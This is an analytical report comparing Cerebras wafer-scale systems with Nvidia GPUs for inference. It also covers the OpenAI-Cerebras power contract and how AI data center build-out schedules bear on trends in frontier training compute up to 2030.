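*The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026), Cerebras' product page for the WSE-3T, lists 250 petaflops and "56× more compute" than Nvidia's B300, without stating the precision or whether the figures assume sparsity. Dividing 250 by 56 gives about 4.5 petaflops for the B300, which matches the sparse 16-bit peak of the version in standard eight-GPU servers.

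Nvidia also sells a slightly faster version in a rack of 72, the GB300 NVL72. It lists the rack at 360 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits with sparsity, or 5 petaFLOP/s per chip. The table below compares one wafer with one of those chips.

| Basis of comparison | WSE-3T (petaFLOP/s) | GB300 chip (petaFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, each maker's sparse figure | 250 | 5 | 50 |
| 16-bit, dense | about 30 | 2.5 | 12 |
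| 8-bit, dense | about 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 4-bit on the GPU, dense | about 30 | 15 | 2 |

The first comparison has the same flaw as the claim that a WSE-3 equals 62 H100s, because the two makers' sparse figures assume different shares of zeros.

The lower rows matter because the wafer gains no arithmetic speed from shorter numbers. Xie and colleagues give it the same peak at 8 bits as at 16, and they write that most companies are moving inference to 4 bits. At 4 bits, one chip of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has a dense peak of 35 petaFLOP/s, more than a whole WSE-3T. The last row overstates Nvidia's performance for models that need more than 4-bit precision. Still, nobody running an ordinary dense model would get 56 times the arithmetic from the wafer.

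### 750 megawatts for OpenAI

Cerebras and OpenAI signed their contract in December 2025 and announced it in January. OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of "AI inference compute capacity", which Cerebras expects to install in stages from 2026 to 2028. Each stage runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to five. OpenAI can also buy another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Cerebras values the deal at more than $20 billion in the prospectus, while The Next Web reports that it was worth "more than $10bn" when signed.

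OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion, which Cerebras may repay in computing capacity. Cerebras in turn gave OpenAI the right to buy 33.4 million shares for almost nothing, though OpenAI can buy all of them only if it takes the full two gigawatts.

Power is a practical unit for such a contract. The deliveries span several years and more than one generation of hardware, so a fixed number of CS-3s would soon have been out of date. Electricity and suitable buildings limit how fast either company can expand, and OpenAI reimburses some of the data center costs. A meter can also measure megawatts without any agreement about numerical precision or whether to count operations on zeros. But megawatts don't measure computing, so the contract's value to OpenAI depends on which hardware Cerebras runs with that power.

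"Compute capacity" suggests the power of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. If it means the power of the whole facility, less of that power is available to the wafers. The next table shows both readings, using 23 kilowatts per CS-3, 130 kilowatts per CS-4 and a 40% allowance for cooling and other overhead.

| | CS-3 only | CS-4 only |
|---|---|---|
| **750 MW of computing equipment** | | |
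| Systems | 32,600 | 5,770 (17,300 wafers) |
| Dense 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 490 | 520 |
| H100-equivalents at 16 bits | 495,000 | 525,000 |
| **750 MW including cooling** | | |
| Systems | 23,300 | 4,120 (12,400 wafers) |
| Dense 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 350 | 370 |
| H100-equivalents at 16 bits | 353,000 | 375,000 |

These are upper estimates, since the network and the companion servers need power too. The hardware generation makes little difference because the CS-4 uses nearly twice the power per wafer for twice the speed. With CS-4s, the first reading would come to about 4,300 of Cerebras's sparse exaflops, more than 40 times what the company had deployed by May 2026.

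It is uncertain whether Cerebras can deliver on time. Xie and colleagues estimate that by 2028 it must ship ten times as many systems as it has in its whole history. The Next Web reports a target of 600 megawatts "live and under contract" by the end of 2027. That phrase also covers data centers that are not yet running.

Revenue will be a poorer guide to deliveries from now on. Cerebras counts the data center costs that OpenAI reimburses as revenue, so revenue could rise because of rent and electricity. It also deducts the value of the shares it gives to customers from revenue, which could make growth in the number of systems look smaller than it is.

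This would be a poor use of electricity for training, so OpenAI is paying for something that peak FLOP/s does not measure. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Memphis, gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents at 8 bits from each megawatt of computing equipment. CS-4s would provide about 350, because they have no faster 8-bit mode.

### Why FLOP/s predicts inference poorly

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the weights involved from memory and perform about two operations with each. If each weight takes up 8 bits, or one byte, that is two operations per byte. The chip can run no faster than its arithmetic circuits allow, and no faster than its memory can supply them:

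**attainable FLOP/s = dense peak, or memory bandwidth × operations per byte, whichever is smaller**

Each GPU in a GB300 rack can read 8 terabytes a second. At two operations per byte, it performs at most 16 teraFLOP/s, less than 1% of its dense 16-bit peak. A WSE-3T can read 43.2 petabytes a second, enough for 86 petaFLOP/s, so it can reach its full peak of about 30 petaFLOP/s. The wafer's maximum speed on this task is nearly 1,900 times that of one GPU, although its dense 16-bit peak is only 12 times as high.

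GPUs catch up by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. With about 300 users, a GB300 chip would perform 600 operations per byte and could come close to its dense 8-bit peak of 5 petaFLOP/s, but each user would wait longer. Processing a user's question suits GPUs for a similar reason, since the model can process all of the question's tokens together. Cerebras now offers the CS-4 with chips from Amazon and AMD that process the question, and the wafers generate the answer.

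Peak FLOP/s can mislead even in comparisons between two Nvidia products. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures a GPU's total tokens per second at a given speed for each user. Xie and colleagues report that GB300 racks produce 20 times as much as H100s when every user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times as much at 120. Going by dense peak FLOP/s, the factor would be 2.5 at 8 bits, or 7.6 if the newer chip computes at 4 bits. Much of the difference comes from memory and the faster network within the rack.

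### A three-trillion-parameter model on 59 wafers

The wafer's memory is fast but small. A WSE-3T holds 44 gigabytes, compared with 288 in the memory beside a single GB300 processor. In *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, Chieng (2026), a Cerebras employee, shows how this limit affects Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters.

1. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes. The model has 93 layers, so one layer needs about 16 gigabytes.
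2. In 24 of the layers, the model looks back at every earlier token. These layers store notes on each token, called the KV cache, for every request in progress. Cerebras puts one such layer on a wafer and leaves the other 28 gigabytes for the cache.
3. The other 69 layers keep only a small summary of fixed size, so two fit on a wafer. They need 35 wafers.
4. The total is 24 + 35 = 59 wafers.

The weights stay in place, and each wafer passes its results to the next. To avoid idle wafers, different wafers work on different requests at the same time, and the space for the KV cache limits how many requests the system can accept at once.

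Memory determines the number of wafers here, and arithmetic hardly matters. Fifty-nine WSE-3Ts have a dense peak of about 1.8 exaFLOP/s. Generating 2,000 tokens a second for one user would take 12 petaFLOP/s, or 0.7% of that peak, even if the model used every parameter for every token, and such models use only some of them. The 59 wafers fill 20 CS-4 racks and draw about 2.6 megawatts. One GB300 rack, with 20 terabytes of GPU memory, could hold 13 copies of the same weights.

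FLOP/s also doesn't measure the delay in moving data between wafers. The model cannot start the next token until the previous one has passed through all 59 wafers. At 2 microseconds per transfer, the transfers take about 118 microseconds, which alone would cap the speed at roughly 8,500 tokens a second for each user. At the CS-3's 5 microseconds, the cap would be about 3,400. Shorter delays therefore help with large models even if the number of operations per second stays the same.

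### Speed for one user and output for all

Memory bandwidth is a better guide to inference speed than FLOP/s, but neither predicts it. Cerebras advertises that a CS-4 wafer has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin, yet it claims answers only "up to 30x" faster than on GPUs. Many GPUs can share one model and combine their bandwidth, while the wafers lose time passing results along. The 30-fold claim is based on a small model, gpt-oss-120b, for which Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens a second per user, according to StorageReview. The Next Web notes that Cerebras did not name the GPU systems in the comparison.

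The rough size of the advantage is still believable. In August, Xie and colleagues expected almost 4,000 tokens a second per user from the CS-4 on leading models, and about 100 from Nvidia's Blackwell chips when serving a reasonable number of users. OpenAI had just started an "Ultrafast" mode that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware about 14 times faster than usual. Three months earlier, the SemiAnalysis team had judged that Cerebras could serve only fairly small models economically.

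Speed for one user is also the measure that favors Cerebras most. The total number of people a system can serve depends on memory, and GPU systems have far more of it at a similar cost. Xie and colleagues calculate that 24 CS-3s cost about as much as five GB300 racks. The wafers hold about 1 terabyte in total, compared with about 100 terabytes in the racks.

The gap matters more for long requests because the KV cache grows with every token. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from programming tools, nearly half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras' public service accepted in May. Xie and colleagues estimated in August that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to handle one request of a million tokens and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. They expected OpenAI to save memory by limiting GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens,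 a quarter of what the model can handle elsewhere.

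## What build-out schedules imply for frontier training compute

An estimate for a single site can easily be 40% too high or too low, but the largest sites have grown so much since 2024 that such errors matter little to the trend. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center at the end of 2026, could in theory perform about 9 × 10^27 operations in a 90-day training run. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26. Several sites due to follow Colossus 2 are late, one by almost a year. H100-equivalents below are at 8-bit precision unless otherwise stated.

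### Growth rates and what they count

| What grows | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak of leading clusters | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Peak of leading company clusters, at the fastest precision from 32 to 8 bits | 2019 to 2025 | 3.0× | 8 months |
| Dense 8-bit peak of the largest site | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest site | August 2024 to June 2026 | 2.3× | 10 months |
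| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Compute used to train the largest models | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2× | 6 months |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | since 2020 | about 5× | 5 months |

The first two rates come from Pilz and colleagues, who fitted the first to 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten largest when they started up. The number of chips per cluster and the speed of each chip both grew by 1.6× a year. Clusters owned by companies grew by 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for those owned by governments and universities. The company rate rises to 3.0× if 8-bit performance is used for chips that support it, because chips that add an 8-bit mode then count as faster.

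A fitted trend can give a very different growth rate from the record. The US government's Summit supercomputer led in January 2019 with 3.46 × 10^18 operations per second, and xAI's Colossus led in March 2025 with 1.98 × 10^20. The record therefore grew 57-fold in about six years, or only 1.9× a year. The fitted rate is higher because Summit was far above the trend at the start. Most of the record's growth came at the end, when it rose eightfold between June 2024 and March 2025.

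Epoch AI estimated its seven-month doubling time from only ten records, starting in the middle of that jump, and several of them were set by the same site. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, so the data are weak evidence that growth has sped up since the period Pilz and colleagues studied.

Epoch AI finds that the record for cluster power grows more slowly (2.3× a year) than the record for computing performance (3.3×), because newer chips perform more operations per watt. The ratio implies an efficiency gain of about 1.4× a year, close to the 1.34× that Pilz and colleagues found for earlier clusters.

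The world figure counts chips sold each quarter, whereas the others describe single machines or models. Epoch AI estimates its growth at about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came out, and 2.5× a year since. Leaving Cerebras out of these totals makes almost no difference, because all the systems it had deployed by May 2026 come to about 6,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 20 million H100-equivalents that the large chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

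Training compute has grown fastest because developers have also trained for longer. The length of the largest runs grew 1.4× a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2, the growth rate in the table for the largest models. Epoch AI gives a higher rate, 5×, for frontier language models alone, with a range of 4× to 6×.

Condor Galaxy also grew quickly, but from a low base. Cerebras went from 0.12 exaFLOP/s with Andromeda in late 2022 to about 0.96 with CG-3 roughly two years later, growing 2.8× a year in dense 16-bit terms. When complete, CG-1 had about 3% of Frontier's peak, and CG-3 had about 1% of the peak of Colossus's first 100,000 H100s. At about 2.4 exaFLOP/s in May 2026, the whole network was still smaller than Summit was in 2019. It amounts to about 1,200 H100-equivalents, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2.

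### The tenfold margin

Pilz and colleagues also checked whether clusters had kept up with the models. For each of the largest training runs, they calculated the peak speed that a cluster would have needed:

**peak needed = training compute ÷ (length of the run in seconds × 0.40)**

The 0.40 is the paper's assumed utilisation. Where a developer had not published the length of a run, the paper estimates it from the trend for other large models. It subtracts that length from the model's publication date to estimate when training started, then compares the peak the run needed with that of the largest company cluster at the time. From 2019 to 2025, the largest cluster consistently had about ten times the peak that the largest run needed.

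The usable margin was often smaller. The researchers counted each cluster's peak speed at its fastest precision, so a developer who trained at 16 bits on H100s had only half that speed and a margin of about five. The calculation also leaves out the experiments developers do before the final training run.

The peak needed grew by 3.4× a year and the clusters by 3.0×, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). If it is real, the margin shrinks by a factor of 3.4 ÷ 3.0, or 1.13, each year. The time until it disappears is:

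**years = ln 10 ÷ ln (growth of peak needed ÷ growth of clusters)**

| Growth of the peak needed | Growth of clusters | Tenfold margin gone after |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4× (trend to 2025) | 3.0× | 18 years |
| 4.2× (runs stop getting longer) | 3.0× | 7 years |
| 5× (the same, at the rate for language models) | 3.0× | 4.5 years |
| 5× | 2.5× | 3.3 years |

Starting from a margin of five shortens each of these times by about 30%.

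The first row is too optimistic, because runs cannot keep getting longer. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest run in 2030 would last 16 months if the trend continued, and the same trend implies about three months in 2025. They cite an earlier analysis that puts the best length well below 16 months. A developer who trains for that long finishes with old chips and old methods, and may do better by starting later.

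xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, suggests that the margin may already be thinner. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known model. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, that takes a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. Colossus, the largest known cluster in early 2025, had 4.0 × 10^20 at 8 bits and half that at 16, so the margin was about 2.5 or 1.2. A longer run would have left more room.

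Developers can get some extra compute from the same chips by training at lower precision. A GB300 chip's dense peak is three times as high at 4 bits as at 8, but the real gain is likely to be smaller, as the *LLMQ* study found when it moved from 16 bits to 8. Training on several sites at once could help more. OpenAI uses the Stargate site in Abilene, shares Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and probably uses Fairwater Wisconsin too. The three sites together have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Colossus 2.

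It is unclear how well training a model across several sites works at full scale. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that training across campuses was uncommon and that developers had demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

### An upper bound for a single run

In June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If one developer used all of it for 90 days at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, the total would be:

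(1.1 × 10^6) × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP

At 16 bits it would be half as much. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the site to 1.475 million.

| Size of Colossus 2 | At 8 bits | Multiple of Grok 4 | At 16 bits | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million (June 2026) | 6.8 × 10^27 | 14 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 7 |
| 1.475 million (latest) | 9.1 × 10^27 | 18 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 9 |

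At its latest size and with 16-bit arithmetic, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in ten days and would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in less than five hours.

The figures in the 8-bit column are probably too high. Meta's 8-bit training of Llama 4 Behemoth reached only 20% of the 8-bit peak if the chips were H100s. At 20% utilisation, an 8-bit run on Colossus 2 would yield no more compute than a 16-bit run at 40%. A run that finished in early December 2026 would also have started in September, when the site was smaller.

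Companies also divide up their sites. The three users of Colossus 2 each have to serve their own customers as well as train models, and Epoch AI does not estimate how they split the chips. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that share includes research, training and inference.

Experiments take a large part of the rest. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says AI companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in the article that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run. Grok 4's training run was very large for its time, but according to Transformer, evaluators did not find the model much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

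This makes the upper bound a better guide to how much research a site could support than to the size of its next model. Lee (2025) uses it this way in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. He calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could train more than 20 models the size of GPT-4 each month at 16 bits, and expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be able to train over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Fairwater is now due to have less than a fifth of its planned capacity by then, enough for about 40 a month.

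No public estimate puts a newer model's training compute above Grok 4's, but one may have used more. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and outsiders need some details of the model or the run to estimate it. Epoch AI found only one model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, xAI's Grok 3, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027.

### How well the schedules held

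In November 2025 Epoch AI published dates by which several sites would pass a gigawatt of total power, including cooling. It published a table of past and expected site sizes in June 2026 and has revised its estimates several times since. The next table compares the November dates, the June sizes and the revised estimates, with sizes in H100-equivalents.

| Site | Forecast of November 2025 | Table of June 2026 | Latest estimate |
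|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1 gigawatt in February 2026; 1.4 million during 2026 | 1.1 million in July 2026 | 1 gigawatt between April and June 2026; 1.475 million |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1 gigawatt in January 2026 | 820,000 in June 2026 | 1 gigawatt in March 2026; 818,000 in October |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1 gigawatt in July 2026 | 1.0 million in November 2026 | 764,000 in September 2026; 1.02 million in November |
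| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | First phase in March 2026; all of it, about 5 million, in September 2027 | 450,000 in April 2026; 890,000 in February 2027 | 446,000 in April 2026; 4.5 million in May 2028 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1 gigawatt in May 2026 | 1.0 million in October 2026 | 770,000, or about 0.8 gigawatts |
| Hyperion (Meta) | First phase in January 2028; about 5 million in the end | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million at the end of 2028; 5.2 million a year later |

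Every site in the table missed at least one date, and most of the delays lasted one to four months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* now gives October for a step that was only days away in the June table. Oracle wrote in April that 200 megawatts were running at Abilene, about half of what Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch AI then moved the date for the last two of the site's eight buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

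Even that date is an estimate. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings to OpenAI, but it had given no date for the other two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts their delivery in November because one of the earlier buildings took seven months from a similar stage of construction.

Hyperion has the longest delay. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* ties its opening to two nearby gas power stations, which the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, expects to finish by the end of 2028. Construction of the data center is not the cause. Satellite images from September showed three finished buildings and several more with their roofs on.

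Prometheus is also late, but part of the shortfall came from a mistake by Epoch AI, which had counted five ordinary data centers and a tent-like building that, according to an industry expert, were not for the AI cluster. Leaving them out lowered the planned size from 1.2 to 1.0 million. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft changed the plan. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, workers replaced the groundwork for the old design with groundwork for nine new buildings. This delayed completion by eight months and cut the expected size by about a tenth.

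A late site can still end up with more computing power than planned, because the owner fills it with newer chips. Epoch AI expects about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power at Hyperion, twice as many as at Colossus 2 today. With Colossus 2's chips, the finished Hyperion site would have 2.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 5.2 million. More than half of its projected computing power therefore depends on chips not yet in large-scale use.

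The forecasts were more accurate about the size of the largest site than about dates. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and its latest estimate is 5% higher.

Sources disagree about when sites became operational partly because, as Epoch AI points out, some companies mean the day a site first draws power and others mean the day its first cluster is running. Microsoft started up the first Fairwater building in April 2026 and called it fully operational on June 23. On August 20, SynMax, a satellite-data company, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found only some sections of the cooling equipment warm, which suggests that the building was not running at full power.

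Reports about the wider industry seem to conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites SynMax data suggesting that about 40% of the American AI sites due in 2026 might be more than three months late, which the companies denied. SemiAnalysis objected that its own forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months.

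Both can be right, because a building that opens in September instead of May is late but still counts in the year-end total, and a forecaster who allowed for delays from the start has little to revise. SemiAnalysis' figure is more useful for estimating how much compute exists at the end of a year, but a four-month delay can determine whether a particular model could have been trained at a particular site.

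### How a sparse figure or a planned machine distorts a trend

If a company gives sparse figures for all its machines and always uses the same factor, the growth rate calculated from them is still correct. Cerebras' advertised 1, 4 and 8 exaflops for Andromeda, CG-1 and CG-3 are each about 8.3 times the dense figure, so both sets of figures grow at the same rate. Mixing sparse and dense figures in a dataset distorts the growth rate, especially if the sparse ones come at the end.

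If the entries in each dataset are evenly spread over time and a researcher mistakenly records the last one at its sparse value, how much this distorts the trend depends on how many entries the trend includes.

| Trend | Mistake in the last entry | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 57 leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 8.3 times too high (Cerebras' factor) | 2.5× becomes 2.6× |
| 10 successive records for the largest site, 2024–2026 | 2 times too high (Nvidia's factor) | 3.3× becomes 4.0× |

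The larger mistake has less effect in the first row because that row includes 56 other clusters, while the series of records is short enough for a single entry to matter.

Counting a machine that exists only on paper can exaggerate growth in computing performance. In March 2024 Cerebras advertised a maximum of 256 exaflops for its new systems. Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s, the largest in Pilz and colleagues' dataset that June, had a dense peak of 24.3 exaFLOP/s. Listing the Cerebras design as a running machine would have put it first in the world, at about ten times the performance of Meta's cluster, and raised the record's apparent growth since January 2019 from 1.4× to 2.2× a year.

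Growth rates inferred from build-out schedules depend heavily on the size and date expected for a single project. In June 2026, comparing the largest running site with Hyperion's expected size in January 2028 implied that dense compute would grow 2.7× a year. With the current size and date for Hyperion's first phase, the same calculation gives 1.7× a year.

Both teams guard against these mistakes by using dense peaks and fitting their trends only to machines that were already running. The older dataset that Epoch AI took over still contains planned machines, and the speed listed for one of them, the second phase of Stargate UAE, is labeled a "very very rough guess". Anyone who downloads the data has to filter out the planned machines.

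### The forecast for 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030. The leading machine would then have two million chips, reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They also gave values for the years in between, and the first of those values can already be tested against Colossus 2.

| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 |
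|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^21 |
| Chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 500,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 600 megawatts | 1.1–1.3 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $24 billion | $25 billion |

The $24 billion hardware cost is the site's estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion multiplied by the share Epoch AI usually assigns to computing hardware, 30 of every 44 dollars. On all four measures, Colossus 2 was about a year ahead of the forecast.

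However, the forecast was for a single cluster, and Colossus 2 may be several, since SpaceX's prospectus lists two clusters and a later expansion. If the expansion is a separate cluster, it is the largest of the three, with about 556,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 500,000 in the forecast.

The number of chips is the least informative of the four measures. New Carlisle had about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips when Epoch AI counted it as 300,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio it now has well over a million chips, more than the forecast allows for June 2028, but its computing power is little more than half that of Colossus 2.

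The record would have to grow by about 2.1× a year from Colossus 2's latest size to reach the forecast 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is slower than any of the computing trends above, but no site that Epoch AI tracks is on course for it. The largest projection is for Hyperion, at 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029, about a quarter of the forecast.

Meta may have larger plans for Hyperion. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports a projected cost of more than $200 billion and ten gas-fired plants totaling over 7 gigawatts. The two figures are roughly consistent. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt for the site, $200 billion would pay for about 5.3 gigawatts of IT power, or 6.3 with cooling. Such a project would come close to the forecast's cost and power, but Epoch AI's schedule includes only about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power through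 the end of 2029.

Even the machine in the forecast would be too small to sustain the past growth rate of training compute. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform 6 × 10^28 operations at 16 bits, or 1.2 × 10^29 at 8 bits. If the largest training run grew by 4.2× a year from Grok 4, that run would need 6.5 × 10^29 operations by mid-2030. A developer would have to use the whole machine for more than a year, or use several such machines at once.

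### What could keep growth going, and what could slow it

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing is growing by 4× a year, and OpenAI's by 3×. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's finances and concluded that a lack of funding was unlikely to be the next obstacle. But it also calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, growth depends on savings and borrowing, and lenders can pull back in less time than it takes to finish a data center.

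Chip supply looks adequate for a single large site. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice as many as in the second quarter and more than Colossus 2 contains. Pilz and colleagues estimated that two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030.

Supply is a tighter limit for the industry as a whole. If training compute grows by 5× a year and world chip sales by 2.5×, one run's share of the world's chips doubles every year unless runs get longer. Training Grok 4 in 90 days at 16 bits would have taken about 160,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's total in late 2025. If that share doubled every year, one run would need as large a share of world compute within about four years as OpenAI had in 2025. Leading developers can delay this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips,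 since together they probably used less than half of the total in 2025.

Power is the most likely obstacle for a single site, as Pilz and colleagues expected and Hyperion's wait for turbines suggests. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that companies will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, that half of those will reach their planned power, and that only 25% of all planned power will be in use. The 25% figure seems too low, because sites that fall short of their planned power will still use some. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 more proposals in the first half of 2026 and reported growing local opposition.

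If opposition or a change of plan stops one project, total planned compute can fall by less than that project would have supplied. Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, has banned future data centers. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, but Epoch AI's June table lists Microsoft as the new user, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents expected there by November 2027.

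The schedules point to slower growth at the largest site over the next year and a half, with compute rising about 2.2× a year from Colossus 2 today to the finished Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028. A data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, could beat that pace. In June, Epoch AI expected it to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. Epoch AI also expected it to reach 990,000 by mid-November 2026, which would have made it the third largest in the world, but it is not among the five largest in the latest list.

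Training compute can grow faster than the sites for a while, because the largest known run used only a small fraction of what Colossus 2 could supply. If the largest runs grow by 4.2× to 5× a year from Grok 4 onward, one of them will need all of Colossus 2 for 90 days by about the middle of 2027, even at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site to be ready by then, so a developer who wants to stay on the trend will have to train for longer or across several sites.
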